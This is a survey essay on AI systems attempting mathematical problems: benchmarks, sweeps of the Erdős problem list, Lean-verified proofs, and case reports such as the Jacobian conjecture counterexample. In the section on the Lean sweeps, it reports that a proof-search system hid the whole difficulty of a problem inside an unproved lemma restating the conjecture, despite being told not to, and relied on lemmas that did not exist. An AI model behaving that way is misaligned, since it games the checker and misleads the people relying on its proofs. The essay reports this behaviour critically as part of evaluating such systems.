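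For the third batch, in October 2026, the organisers allowed proofs of up to 12 pages and introduced negative marks for wrong answers, so that a system could score higher by declining a question than by answering it wrongly. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a harness from a team led from ETH Zürich, got nine of ten right for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra, its main base model, got seven by itself for $36. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the other scores. MerLean, another harness, got four. Siege, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, declined five questions and got three of the other five right. Humanize, whose base model is the open-weight Kimi K3, got none. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system.

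ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. But the problems and the marking had changed, and ten problems is a small sample. A system that solves 70% of such problems would solve at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time.

### Automatic and expert grading compared

GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 70% on First Proof, where answers have no quick check. The best model tested on HorizonMath, which has an automatic checker, solved 6% of the unsolved problems. The benchmarks differ in difficulty and in the models tested, so these rates don't show that problems without a quick check are easier for AI. Every First Proof question has a short proof that somebody has already found. The unsolved HorizonMath problems have no known answer in the required form, some may have none, and the models tested on them were older. A fair comparison would need checkable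 and uncheckable problems of equal difficulty, which neither benchmark provides.

Grading costs are easier to compare. HorizonMath's programs graded about a thousand answers, and experts had to examine only a handful closely. In First Proof's third batch, thirty experts met for two days to grade about 45 answers. If they all worked full days at $100 an hour, grading GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost about $10,000, about 300 times as much as producing them. The mathematician Martin Hairer told Johnson that, with AI proofs in general, "it's actually quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right".

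Experts are also less consistent than a program that checks, for example, a Latin square. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reuses the second batch to test AI graders. It excludes one system whose proofs had many errors, then keeps only the proofs on which the referees agreed, 16 of about 29. Some of the disagreements were small, such as between "flawless" and "minor revisions".

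Replacing the experts with an AI judge would save money but weaken the check. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* graded its own system on the third batch by having a language model compare the results with the published answers, and it notes that this grading does not review the proofs, so a lucky guess could pass.

Experts can judge almost any kind of mathematics. A rule that every answer must be machine-checkable would exclude most of the ten questions in the second batch. One was whether a certain shape, built from a string of symbols, can always be shrunk to a point. The answer is no, and a single string is enough to show it, so a program could probably check a counterexample. Another was to find a combinatorial meaning for some coefficients. A program could compare the numbers in small cases, but a person would have to decide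 whether the interpretation is meaningful. The other eight call for a general argument or an infinite object, so a benchmark like HorizonMath would have excluded them.

Selecting for checkable problems can mislead in either direction. If AI is especially well suited to such problems, as Epoch AI thinks possible, progress on its collection would overstate progress elsewhere. In the other direction, a low score on HorizonMath would not have led anyone to expect nine out of ten on First Proof. People choose the questions in both kinds of test, so neither measures how well AI can choose them. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions, which they consider at least as important as proofs.

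## Systematic attempts on the Erdős problems

Bloom's public list of Erdős problems is more than ten times as long as HorizonMath. Several teams have run AI systems on large parts of the list and counted the failures. A finite computation could settle only about 6% of the unresolved problems, so nearly every answer is a proof that people or Lean must check.

Bloom began the list in early 2023 to keep track of which problems mathematicians had solved. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, between five and six a month. Some of those solutions were years old, and the label changed only because someone noticed them.

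### Ten problems that already had solutions

In the autumn of 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave one of the problems to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper that solved it. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used the model to find lost solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another 11.

Sellke wrote in October that the problems were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, went further, posting that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about, and "open" on his site means only that he is unaware of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

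Some of the solutions GPT-5 found were harder to find than Olson (2025) suggests in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, which describes the model as having scraped answers off the internet. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* explains why. The solution to problem 1043, about polynomials, is a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated. For problem 750, the model found a 1982 paper about a slightly different question and supplied the missing step. The 1982 paper shows that certain graphs have a two-colourable part containing nearly all the points. The larger colour class contains nearly half the points, with no lines between them, which is what Erdős had asked for.

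So GPT-5 had done something useful. What Weil got wrong was who had solved the problems.

### The Gemini sweep

From 2 to 9 December 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe what happened to the answers, which were in ordinary mathematical prose:

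1. An AI verifier went through them and passed 212 as potentially correct.
2. Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly discarded the ones they could see were wrong or beside the point. This left 27.
3. Specialists examined the 27 and searched for earlier solutions.

Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 were wrong. Another 50 were correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Only 13 correctly answered the intended question, and nine of those problems already had a published solution. Aletheia had found the published solution to five of them and worked out its own for the other four. That left four new results, two of which solved only part of a problem.

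More than two-thirds of the graded answers that the AI verifier had accepted were wrong, and about four in five of the correct ones did not answer the intended question. The attempt produced new results for 0.6% of the 700 problems. *From Solvers to Research* warns that 13 out of 700, or 1.9%, is not a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions found in the literature, and the 700 include problems that were not really open.

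Feng and colleagues do not think any of the four new results would make a research paper on its own, and compare some of them to student exercises. They consider the best to be problem 1051, which asks whether a certain infinite sum must be irrational when its terms shrink fast enough. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original answer accepted it, and one rejected it because a key step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without details. The graders still disagreed after discussing it, so the team published the answer from another run. An AI system later used 8,513 lines of Lean to formalize a paper that generalizes the result (*LeanMarathon*, 2026), so the theorem is no longer in doubt.

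### The sweeps in Lean

A second DeepMind team avoided wrong proofs by accepting only answers that Lean had verified. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran a system called AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures. Each run starts from a file with the conjecture and a gap where the proof should be. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, Lean reports the errors, and the model tries again. The system can hand smaller steps to AlphaProof, and cheaper models rank the unfinished proofs so later attempts can build on the promising ones. A run stops after 3,000 rounds if it has not found a proof.

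AlphaProof Nexus proved nine of the 353 statements, at a few hundred dollars each. That price excludes the attempts on the other 344.

The failed attempts show the kinds of errors Lean caught. The system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the conjecture in slightly different words, even when told not to. It also relied on supposedly established lemmas that did not exist. A hurried reader might miss either error in a prose proof.

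*FrontierMath Erdős* re-examined the nine statements, which belong to seven problems, and counts four of the problems as unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth is resolved depends on how one reads the question. The other two remain open because AlphaProof Nexus had settled only some parts or a variant. *h1* (2026) reports a later rerun of six of the nine statements, in which a different system solved five. The system failed on the sixth, from problem 125, because every attempt ran into Lean's time limits.

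Bloom chose conjectures for *FrontierMath Erdős* that he thought would each merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models had one attempt at each of the 68, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none.

| | Feng and colleagues, December 2025 | Tsoukalas and colleagues, May 2026 | *FrontierMath Erdős*, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 problems | 353 Lean statements | 68 conjectures |
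| Answers that passed the automatic check | 212 | at least 11 | 2 |
| Wrong | 137 of the 200 graded | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, but for a misstated or unintended question | 50 | at least 2, later corrected and solved again | none known |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 9 | none known | none known |
| New | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| New, as a share of attempts | 0.6% | 2.5% | 3% |

The three rates are not directly comparable because the models improved, the budgets differed, and Bloom's 68 conjectures are much harder than the average problem on his list.

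Epoch AI also gave GPT-6 Astra extra attempts, some with larger budgets. These brought the number of conjectures it solved to five, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. The model solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them. The small model that Iyengar studied showed a similar split on much easier problems.

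### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof that Lean accepts can still answer the wrong question, and problem 741 shows how much one word can matter. If A is a set of whole numbers and the sums of two members of A have positive density, can A always be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density?

The density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers up to N that belong to it. Some sets have no exact density because this share never settles. For the numbers whose first digit is 1, it keeps swinging between 1/9 and 5/9, which are the set's lower and upper densities. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the claim for exact density and then proved it for upper density. The version for lower density was still open in September 2026. Lean can confirm both results but not which of the three versions Erdős meant.

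To catch such mistakes, Formal Conjectures includes many small checks that definitions behave as expected in easy cases, alongside its 1,642 open conjectures and 2,923 solved ones. The maintainers also regularly have AlphaProof try to prove or disprove statements in the collection, and when they inspect the results, they mainly find wrong statements. A sudden proof of an open conjecture is therefore a reason to reread the statement.

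Some of the errors that *Formal Conjectures* describes are easy to follow:

- One definition was meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. It required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd, but beyond the highest power the coefficients are all zero, which is even. So no polynomial qualified.
- A problem by the mathematician Ben Green concerns two sets of whole numbers up to N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The formal version asked whether adding a member of one to a member of the other must always produce a composite number somewhere. Green meant this for large N. As written, N = 1 refutes it, because both sets can be {1}, and the only sum is 2, a prime.
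- Problem 918 asks for a certain enormous graph. Every part of it with ℵ₁ points, the smallest uncountable number, should need at most countably many colours. A later paper by Erdős left out "at most", and so did a draft formalization. But if countably many colours are enough for ℵ₁ points, some colour covers ℵ₁ of them. Those points have no lines between them and need only one colour, so no graph can meet the altered condition. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft, which helped expose the mistake.

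The project has frozen two sets of 100 statements for comparing systems. Every statement in one of them, the open set, counted as unsolved at the start, and the project's first runs, on modest budgets, solved none. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved. Thirteen have formal proofs, one follows from another new result, and three turned out to be already solved in the literature.

The other set contains no open problems. Half of its statements are solved research problems, and the rest are textbook results and tests of definitions. Four of the statements are unprovable, so the maximum score is 96%. Claude Opus 5 proved 39% of the set in one attempt and 68% when it could use Lean and revise. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 27% to 62%. Extra time and text probably account for some of the gain, but it is also consistent with the idea that a reliable checker makes an unreliable generator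 more useful.

### How to check that an answer is new

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 to solve problem 333. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had already found the published solution, but DeepMind had not yet released its results.

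Barreto and Price's next success, problem 728, held up better. They found a solution with GPT-5.2 Pro by 4 January 2026. Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic, certified it in Lean, and nobody could find an earlier proof. But Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones, and Liu describes the problem as minor. *Formal Conjectures* also uses it as its example of a mathematical error in the original source, so someone first had to work out what Erdős probably meant.

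Calling a solution new is another claim that something is absent, in this case an earlier solution, and such claims can be slow to settle. Feng and colleagues' count of new solutions fell from nine at one stage to five in the first published version of their paper and four in the version of 5 February 2026. Each drop came from someone finding an earlier solution, not from a mistake in the mathematics. They write that searching for earlier solutions and working out whether each answer addressed the intended question together took longer than anything else in the project, and that formal verification helps with neither.

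The repeated false alarms occur partly because the solutions are often simple enough for earlier authors to have passed over them. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors apparently did not realise they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 is nearly the same as a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder reported that Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof for problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, but that problem also turned out to have an earlier solution, by a different argument.

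A model can also reproduce a published proof without its user knowing the source. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof. They later learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. When they asked about the question directly in a new session, the model found Alon's paper.

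Language models create this problem, but they also make it easier to deal with. After the October episode, Bloom, Tao and others began posting reports that models had searched for a solution to a given problem and found none. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls such a report a "soft certificate". It gets stronger as the searches improve, but it does not become a proof.

A search cannot settle what Erdős meant. He died in 1996, so nobody can ask him which kind of density he had in mind. Bloom's site had copied problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's own papers, and Aletheia solved it correctly as written. Outside experts then explained that Erdős had misstated it.

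### The tally

In early 2026, Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved since the previous October, mostly through literature search. Bloom's database listed 483 of 1,179 problems as solved in January and 565 of 1,217 in early August. The increase of 82 in about six months is roughly 13 a month, more than twice the rate before AI searches began, although some of those problems may already have been solved when they were added. The total was 576 by 17 October, probably without most of OpenAI's October proofs.

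The harder problems were solved faster than the September benchmark results suggested. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* under the standard conditions, but 17 had solutions by 29 October. The 17 are not a success rate in the same sense, because they include solutions from any source, with any budget and any number of attempts. The Decoder reported in January that a database of AI attempts showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, but that figure is now mainly of historical interest.

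### The list as a sample of mathematics

In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Tao says that models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit". The Erdős list has many such problems. In his notes on AI contributions, which The Decoder summarizes, Tao writes that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones have never been seriously studied. A problem may therefore have stayed open for 50 years because no one was working on it.

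Bloom long objected to using his list as a benchmark for this reason. Many of the problems that AI solved first were obscure, and their solutions slightly changed well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance problem, whose solution he and Adamczewski call "a watershed moment". Problem 1196, which Price solved by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement, falls in between. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Nature that the result is "reasonably interesting", unlike the AI solutions of the preceding months.

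Success rates also depend on how the prompt is worded. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier than they were. A sweep that uses the same plain prompt for every problem may therefore understate what a model can do.

The Lean sweeps have a further bias because they cover only problems that someone has formalized. The whole list is also biased towards number theory and combinatorics. Bloom said in Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) that AI does better at some kinds of mathematics than others, and that it had not yet produced anything interesting in category theory, a highly abstract field that studies the relations between mathematical structures.

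## Case reports: counterexamples and constructions

The best-known AI results in mathematics come from individual announcements. These are poor evidence of how often AI succeeds, but they show what it can do and how much work its results take to check. The four results below, from May to August 2026, are all examples or counterexamples, but only one can be confirmed by a short calculation.

### The Jacobian conjecture

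A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and produces a new list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

The *Jacobian determinant* of a map is the determinant of the table of its partial derivatives, and it measures how much the map scales volume near each point. In the example it is 1 everywhere. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, its determinant must be a nonzero constant. The Jacobian conjecture is the converse, that every polynomial map on the complex numbers whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

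The mathematician Melissa Lee recounts the history of the Jacobian conjecture in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (Monash Lens). Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939. Many people, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, claimed proofs, but all the proofs contained subtle errors.

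The counterexample sends (x, y, z) to (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Three different points all end up at (−1/4, 0, 0). One is (0, 0, −1/4). Another is (1, −3/2, 13/2), and changing the signs of its x and y gives the third, (−1, 3/2, 13/2). At the point with x = 1, both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

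f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points at once, so there is none.

The other half of the check is that the determinant is constant. A computer algebra system can simply expand it. A substitution adapted from Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, makes it short enough to do by hand. Write u = 1 + xy and g = 2 − 3xy − x²z. Then, wherever x is not 0,

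f₁ = (u + u² − gu³)/x²

f₂ = (2 + 4u − 3gu²)/x

f₃ = gx

1. When one map follows another, their determinants multiply. So split the map into two steps, from (x, y, z) to (x, u, g) and from there to (f₁, f₂, f₃).
2. The first step has determinant −x³.
3. The determinant of the second step is a sum of two parts, (3g²u⁴ − 2gu³ − 3gu²)/x³ and (2 + 3gu² + 2gu³ − 3g²u⁴)/x³. Everything cancels except 2/x³.
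4. The product is −2. Since the determinant is a polynomial, and it equals −2 wherever x is not 0, it must equal −2 everywhere.

By 20 July, the day after the announcement, the proof assistant Isabelle had confirmed all this. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also proves in Isabelle that the conjecture fails in every dimension above three, by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

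Language models were less reliable checkers. The blogger minimaxir (2026) gave the map to 14 of them without web search. Seven confirmed it, and five wrongly concluded that the determinant was not constant. Of the other two, one asked for more information and one ran out of space.

The conjecture remains open in two dimensions. According to Gao's paper, revised on 4 November, the new counterexamples do not affect that case. Earlier work rules out two-dimensional counterexamples of degree 100 or less.

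### How the map was found

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted the formula on X on the night of 19 July. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), he thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for asking about the problem, and Claude Fable 5 for working on it during the World Cup final. Lee wrote a few days later that neither the prompt nor the model's output was public. It is therefore unclear how many attempts Fable needed or how much Alpöge contributed.

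Blind search is unlikely to have produced the counterexample. By the formula Terence Tao uses for a rough count in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the determinant of a map of degree seven could have up to 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to vanish. The three polynomials that make up the map have only 360 coefficients in total, 120 each.

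The map has a symmetry that makes the problem much smaller. Multiplying x by any nonzero number λ, dividing y by λ and dividing z by λ² divides f₁ by λ², divides f₂ by λ and multiplies f₃ by λ. Finding a map with this symmetry and the same degrees as Alpöge's means choosing only 20 coefficients to satisfy 23 equations. As with the 17-point colouring, a good guess about symmetry could have made the search feasible, but it is not clear whether Fable made that guess.

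Mathew said of the result that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Several mathematicians supplied one within days. In Tao's version, the map is a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one:

1. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is such a product in three ways, because any of its three factors could be the linear one. So the cubic alone does not determine the two polynomials that produced it.
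2. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly. Someone who knew the original linear factor can therefore tell which new factor corresponds to it, as long as it shares no root with the quadratic. So the multiplication can be undone locally but not globally.
3. The linear and quadratic polynomials have five coefficients between them. One condition keeps their roots apart and another fixes one coefficient of the cubic, which leaves three dimensions.
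4. The resulting three-dimensional set could have had a complicated shape. With the right choice of coefficient to fix, polynomial formulas turn it into ordinary three-dimensional space.

Tao still calls the last step a miracle and has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it. In September, Arno van den Essen, who wrote a book on the conjecture, published *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The example now looks much less mysterious than it did in July, but mathematicians found these explanations after they already had the example.

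### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a better arrangement and conjectured that no arrangement was much better. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.001, he thought the number of pairs would be below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough.

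No single arrangement of points can refute the conjecture, because it only concerns large n. For example, a regular hexagon and its centre have seven points and 12 unit distances, which is about 7 to the power 1.28, but the conjecture allows this. A disproof needs an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of unit distances always exceeds n to the same fixed power above 1.

Erdős's arrangement is a rescaled grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so each grid point away from the edge has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. Using 1,105, which is 17 times 65, doubles the number of neighbours to 32. But each further doubling requires another, larger prime, which makes the distance longer and so requires a larger grid. As a result, the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any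 fixed power of n.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. The proof replaces the whole numbers behind Erdős's grid with larger number systems from algebraic number theory. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a number system in which every number has f complex coordinates. Take the numbers whose coordinates all lie within a fixed range. There are at most Aᶠ of them, where A does not depend on f.
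2. Plot each number in the plane using only its first coordinate. Different numbers land on different points.
3. Show that the system contains many numbers whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. Adding one of these to any other number moves its point by exactly one unit.
4. Deduce that there are at least Bᶠ unit distances, where B is larger than A and also does not depend on f. With n points, that is at least n to the power log B/log A, which is above 1.

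The difficult part is finding suitable number systems for larger and larger f. Their numbers must not become too sparse, and a chosen prime, 101 in one example, must keep splitting into as many factors as possible. In that example, such systems exist if a certain group with five generators and at most six relations is infinite. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich guarantees that a group of this kind is infinite if the number of relations is at most a quarter of the square of the number of generators, which is 6.25 here.

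In this version the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is so close to 1 that the guaranteed number of unit distances reaches 2n only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Nobody could therefore confirm the result by drawing the points and counting. Will Sawin of Princeton later raised the exponent to 1.014.

Checking the disproof therefore meant checking a proof, which OpenAI asked outside specialists to do. Nine mathematicians wrote the companion paper. One of them, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the argument in detail. Bloom writes that the original proof was completely valid but that people significantly improved it.

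Bloom also explains why mathematicians had missed the construction. To find it, someone would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to generalize his grid to other number systems, and know enough class field theory (the branch of algebraic number theory involved) to complete it. Each condition was unlikely, and few people would have met all four.

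### A non-sofic group and a Ramsey bound

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results by an unreleased version of its Astra model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. The figure excludes unsuccessful attempts. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company also tried other major problems without success (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*), but OpenAI did not say how many (Willison 2026).

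One of the ten is the first example of a *non-sofic group*. A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be done one after another, such as the rotations of a cube. The integers also form a group, with each number standing for a step of that length along a line. Mikhail Gromov introduced soficity in 1999. Roughly, a group is sofic if shuffles of a finite set can imitate any finite part of the group as closely as one likes. In a good imitation, doing two shuffles in a row has nearly the same effect as the shuffle for the combined operation, and the shuffle for every operation except "do nothing" moves nearly all the points. The group of integers is sofic because steps around a very long circle look like steps along a line.

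Every group that anyone had managed to analyse was sofic. A non-sofic group is a single object, but showing that it is non-sofic means ruling out good approximations on finite sets of every size. No finite list of checks can do that, so this existence claim needs a general proof, like the claim about 18 points.

Another of the ten concerns the Ramsey number R(3, 3, …, 3) with k threes. This is the smallest number of points for which colouring every line between them with k colours always produces a single-colour triangle. The question, Erdős problem 183, was whether this number grows faster than every exponential function of k, and Astra proved that it does.

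Colourings of particular sizes can't settle this either. Two colours are enough for five points if the sides of a pentagon are red and its diagonals blue. Replacing each point with a copy of the whole pattern, coloured with two new colours, gives a colouring of 25 points with four colours. Repeating this multiplies the number of points by 5 for every two extra colours, or by about 2.24 per colour. Starting from the colouring of 50 points with four colours improves the factor to about 2.66. Any fixed starting pattern gives a fixed factor, so the growth is only exponential. Astra's proof had to show that the factor can be made arbitrarily large.

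The same model wrote a Lean proof of each result. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the manuscripts run to 249 pages and the Lean proofs contain no unproven steps. As with the Erdős problems, people still have to check that each formal statement expresses the intended claim. For the non-sofic group, that includes checking the definition of soficity. If the definition required perfect imitation instead of close imitation, some known groups would count as non-sofic, and Lean would accept a correct proof of a much less interesting result. thezvi gives a similar warning about all ten results, but adds that they looked good so far.

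### Why so many examples?

Gowers first heard about the unit distance result in a video call and mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting to the idea that mathematicians might soon be finished. The next morning he learned that the model had disproved it, which he describes as a big relief. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky, but he thought a proof would need a major new idea.

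Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take up k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. This resembles Levin's measure, with a human expert in place of a computer. For the unit distance problem, one hint would be to look for a counterexample. That is nominally a single bit, but it should count for more because hardly anyone thought of it. Sawin suggested another hint, to use number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the full set of hints would be fairly short, and that the 2010s proof of a closely related conjecture about distinct distances would have needed a longer set.

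In August he returned to the subject in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), a post on his blog. He notes that the most famous problems AI had solved by then had almost all fallen to examples or counterexamples, including the four above. The obvious explanation is that models are good at proving statements that begin with "there exists". Gowers rejects it by comparing two theorems:

- Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number N such that, for every odd n above N, there are three primes that add up to n.
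- Efim Gluskin proved in 1981 that there is a positive number c such that, for every n, there are two n-dimensional *normed spaces* at least cn apart. A normed space is a space with a rule for measuring length, and the distance between two of them is, roughly, how much one must be distorted to match the other.

Vinogradov's theorem and Gluskin's theorem both have the form "there is a number such that, for every n, there are objects with a certain property", but mathematicians see Vinogradov's as a general theorem and Gluskin's as an example. Gowers thinks the difference lies in the role of n. In Vinogradov's theorem the whole difficulty is making the primes add up to n, whereas in Gluskin's it is trivial to find spaces with n dimensions and the difficulty is finding two that are far apart.

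Gowers adds that proofs of general theorems are full of existence problems too. A proof by induction, for example, often requires finding a stronger statement that is easier to carry from one step to the next. A talent for existence statements in general should therefore help with every kind of theorem.

Whether an example counts as a counterexample also depends on what people expected. Gowers did not think many experts firmly believed all groups were sofic, and he had once tried to prove the Ramsey result that Astra proved. He sees both as examples more than counterexamples. The Jacobian and unit distance results are counterexamples in the full sense.

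Gowers's explanation is that models know a great deal of mathematics and can make many failed attempts. Some ways of finding examples suit these strengths, such as trying standard examples one after another, picking an object at random, or building one step by step to meet a list of easy conditions. Other ways require a sense of whether an approach is making progress, such as starting with a vague object and adding properties as the proof requires them, or making a guess, working out what is wrong with it and improving it. Gowers suspects that experienced mathematicians still have an advantage there, because they have a "nose" for which lines to abandon.

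His evidence for this is informal. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often proposed approaches that seemed much less promising on reflection. It also tended to end by reducing the problem to a narrower one, but even several reductions in a row could leave the problem no closer to a solution. He suggests that models are trained mostly on finished proofs, with few records of dead ends, and that a system that can search quickly has less need to choose carefully. He expects models to improve soon, and writes that his post may be of interest mainly as a record of early August 2026.

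A checker that gives a score can replace some of the judgement needed to recognise promising attempts. Improving a guess step by step is one of the methods that Gowers thinks require judgement, but AlphaEvolve does this by using the score to choose which candidates to keep. His argument is strongest for problems where partial attempts can't be scored, which includes most searches for a proof.

Rafi and the security expert Bruce Schneier gave a similar account that month in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security. They divide AI's results into two categories. The first is counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, with the Jacobian conjecture as their main example. The second is results from applying known techniques that experts on the problem did not know or did not think to use. They put the unit distance result in the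 second category, although it is also a counterexample. They argue that an expert in algebraic number theory who set out to disprove the unit distance conjecture would probably have succeeded, but nobody with that expertise had a reason to try. They had not yet seen AI develop a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

### The theorems of October and November

Even in August, about six of OpenAI's ten results were general theorems, such as upper bounds on the density of sphere packings, rather than examples. These theorems attracted less attention than the non-sofic group.

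Until October, AI's most famous results were nearly all examples. That month, OpenAI proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist and also proved the generalized quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which implies this. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. No example could have proved any of these results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) explains that L-functions, which generalize the zeta function, help mathematicians study how primes interact with other numbers. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a real number very close to 1 at which one of these functions equals zero. Numerical checks made such zeros seem unlikely but could not rule them out, because there are infinitely many L-functions.

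Gowers's explanation holds up better than the pattern it was meant to explain, because breadth and many attempts can produce general theorems too. Within weeks, mathematicians found much simpler proofs that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. Ben Green of Oxford obtained one through conversations with Astra, and Kevin Barreto shortened the argument to three pages by using more elementary classical methods. One would expect such a short proof from known tools if the right hints were few, and it also fits Rafi and Schneier's second category.

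Their explanation for the gap fits Landau–Siegel zeros less well. In the unit distance problem, the people with the right expertise weren't looking, and most of those who were looking tried to prove a false statement. With Landau–Siegel zeros, specialists were working in the right direction. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Quanta Magazine that he had tried to prove the zeros do not exist, and he and others had spent decades on the problem.

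Gowers had also argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would already have produced "much more of a flood of results". OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs in October looks like such a flood, but it does not show that models can recognise early which ideas are worth pursuing, since a fast system that abandons bad ideas late could produce as many. He proposed a stricter test, a proof whose method is as surprising as that of the 2016 solution of the cap set problem, which was unlike anything he had thought of trying and started a wave of new work. It will be difficult to judge whether the October proofs meet this test, because a method can look ordinary once other people have simplified it.

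## Case reports: theorems certified by a proof assistant

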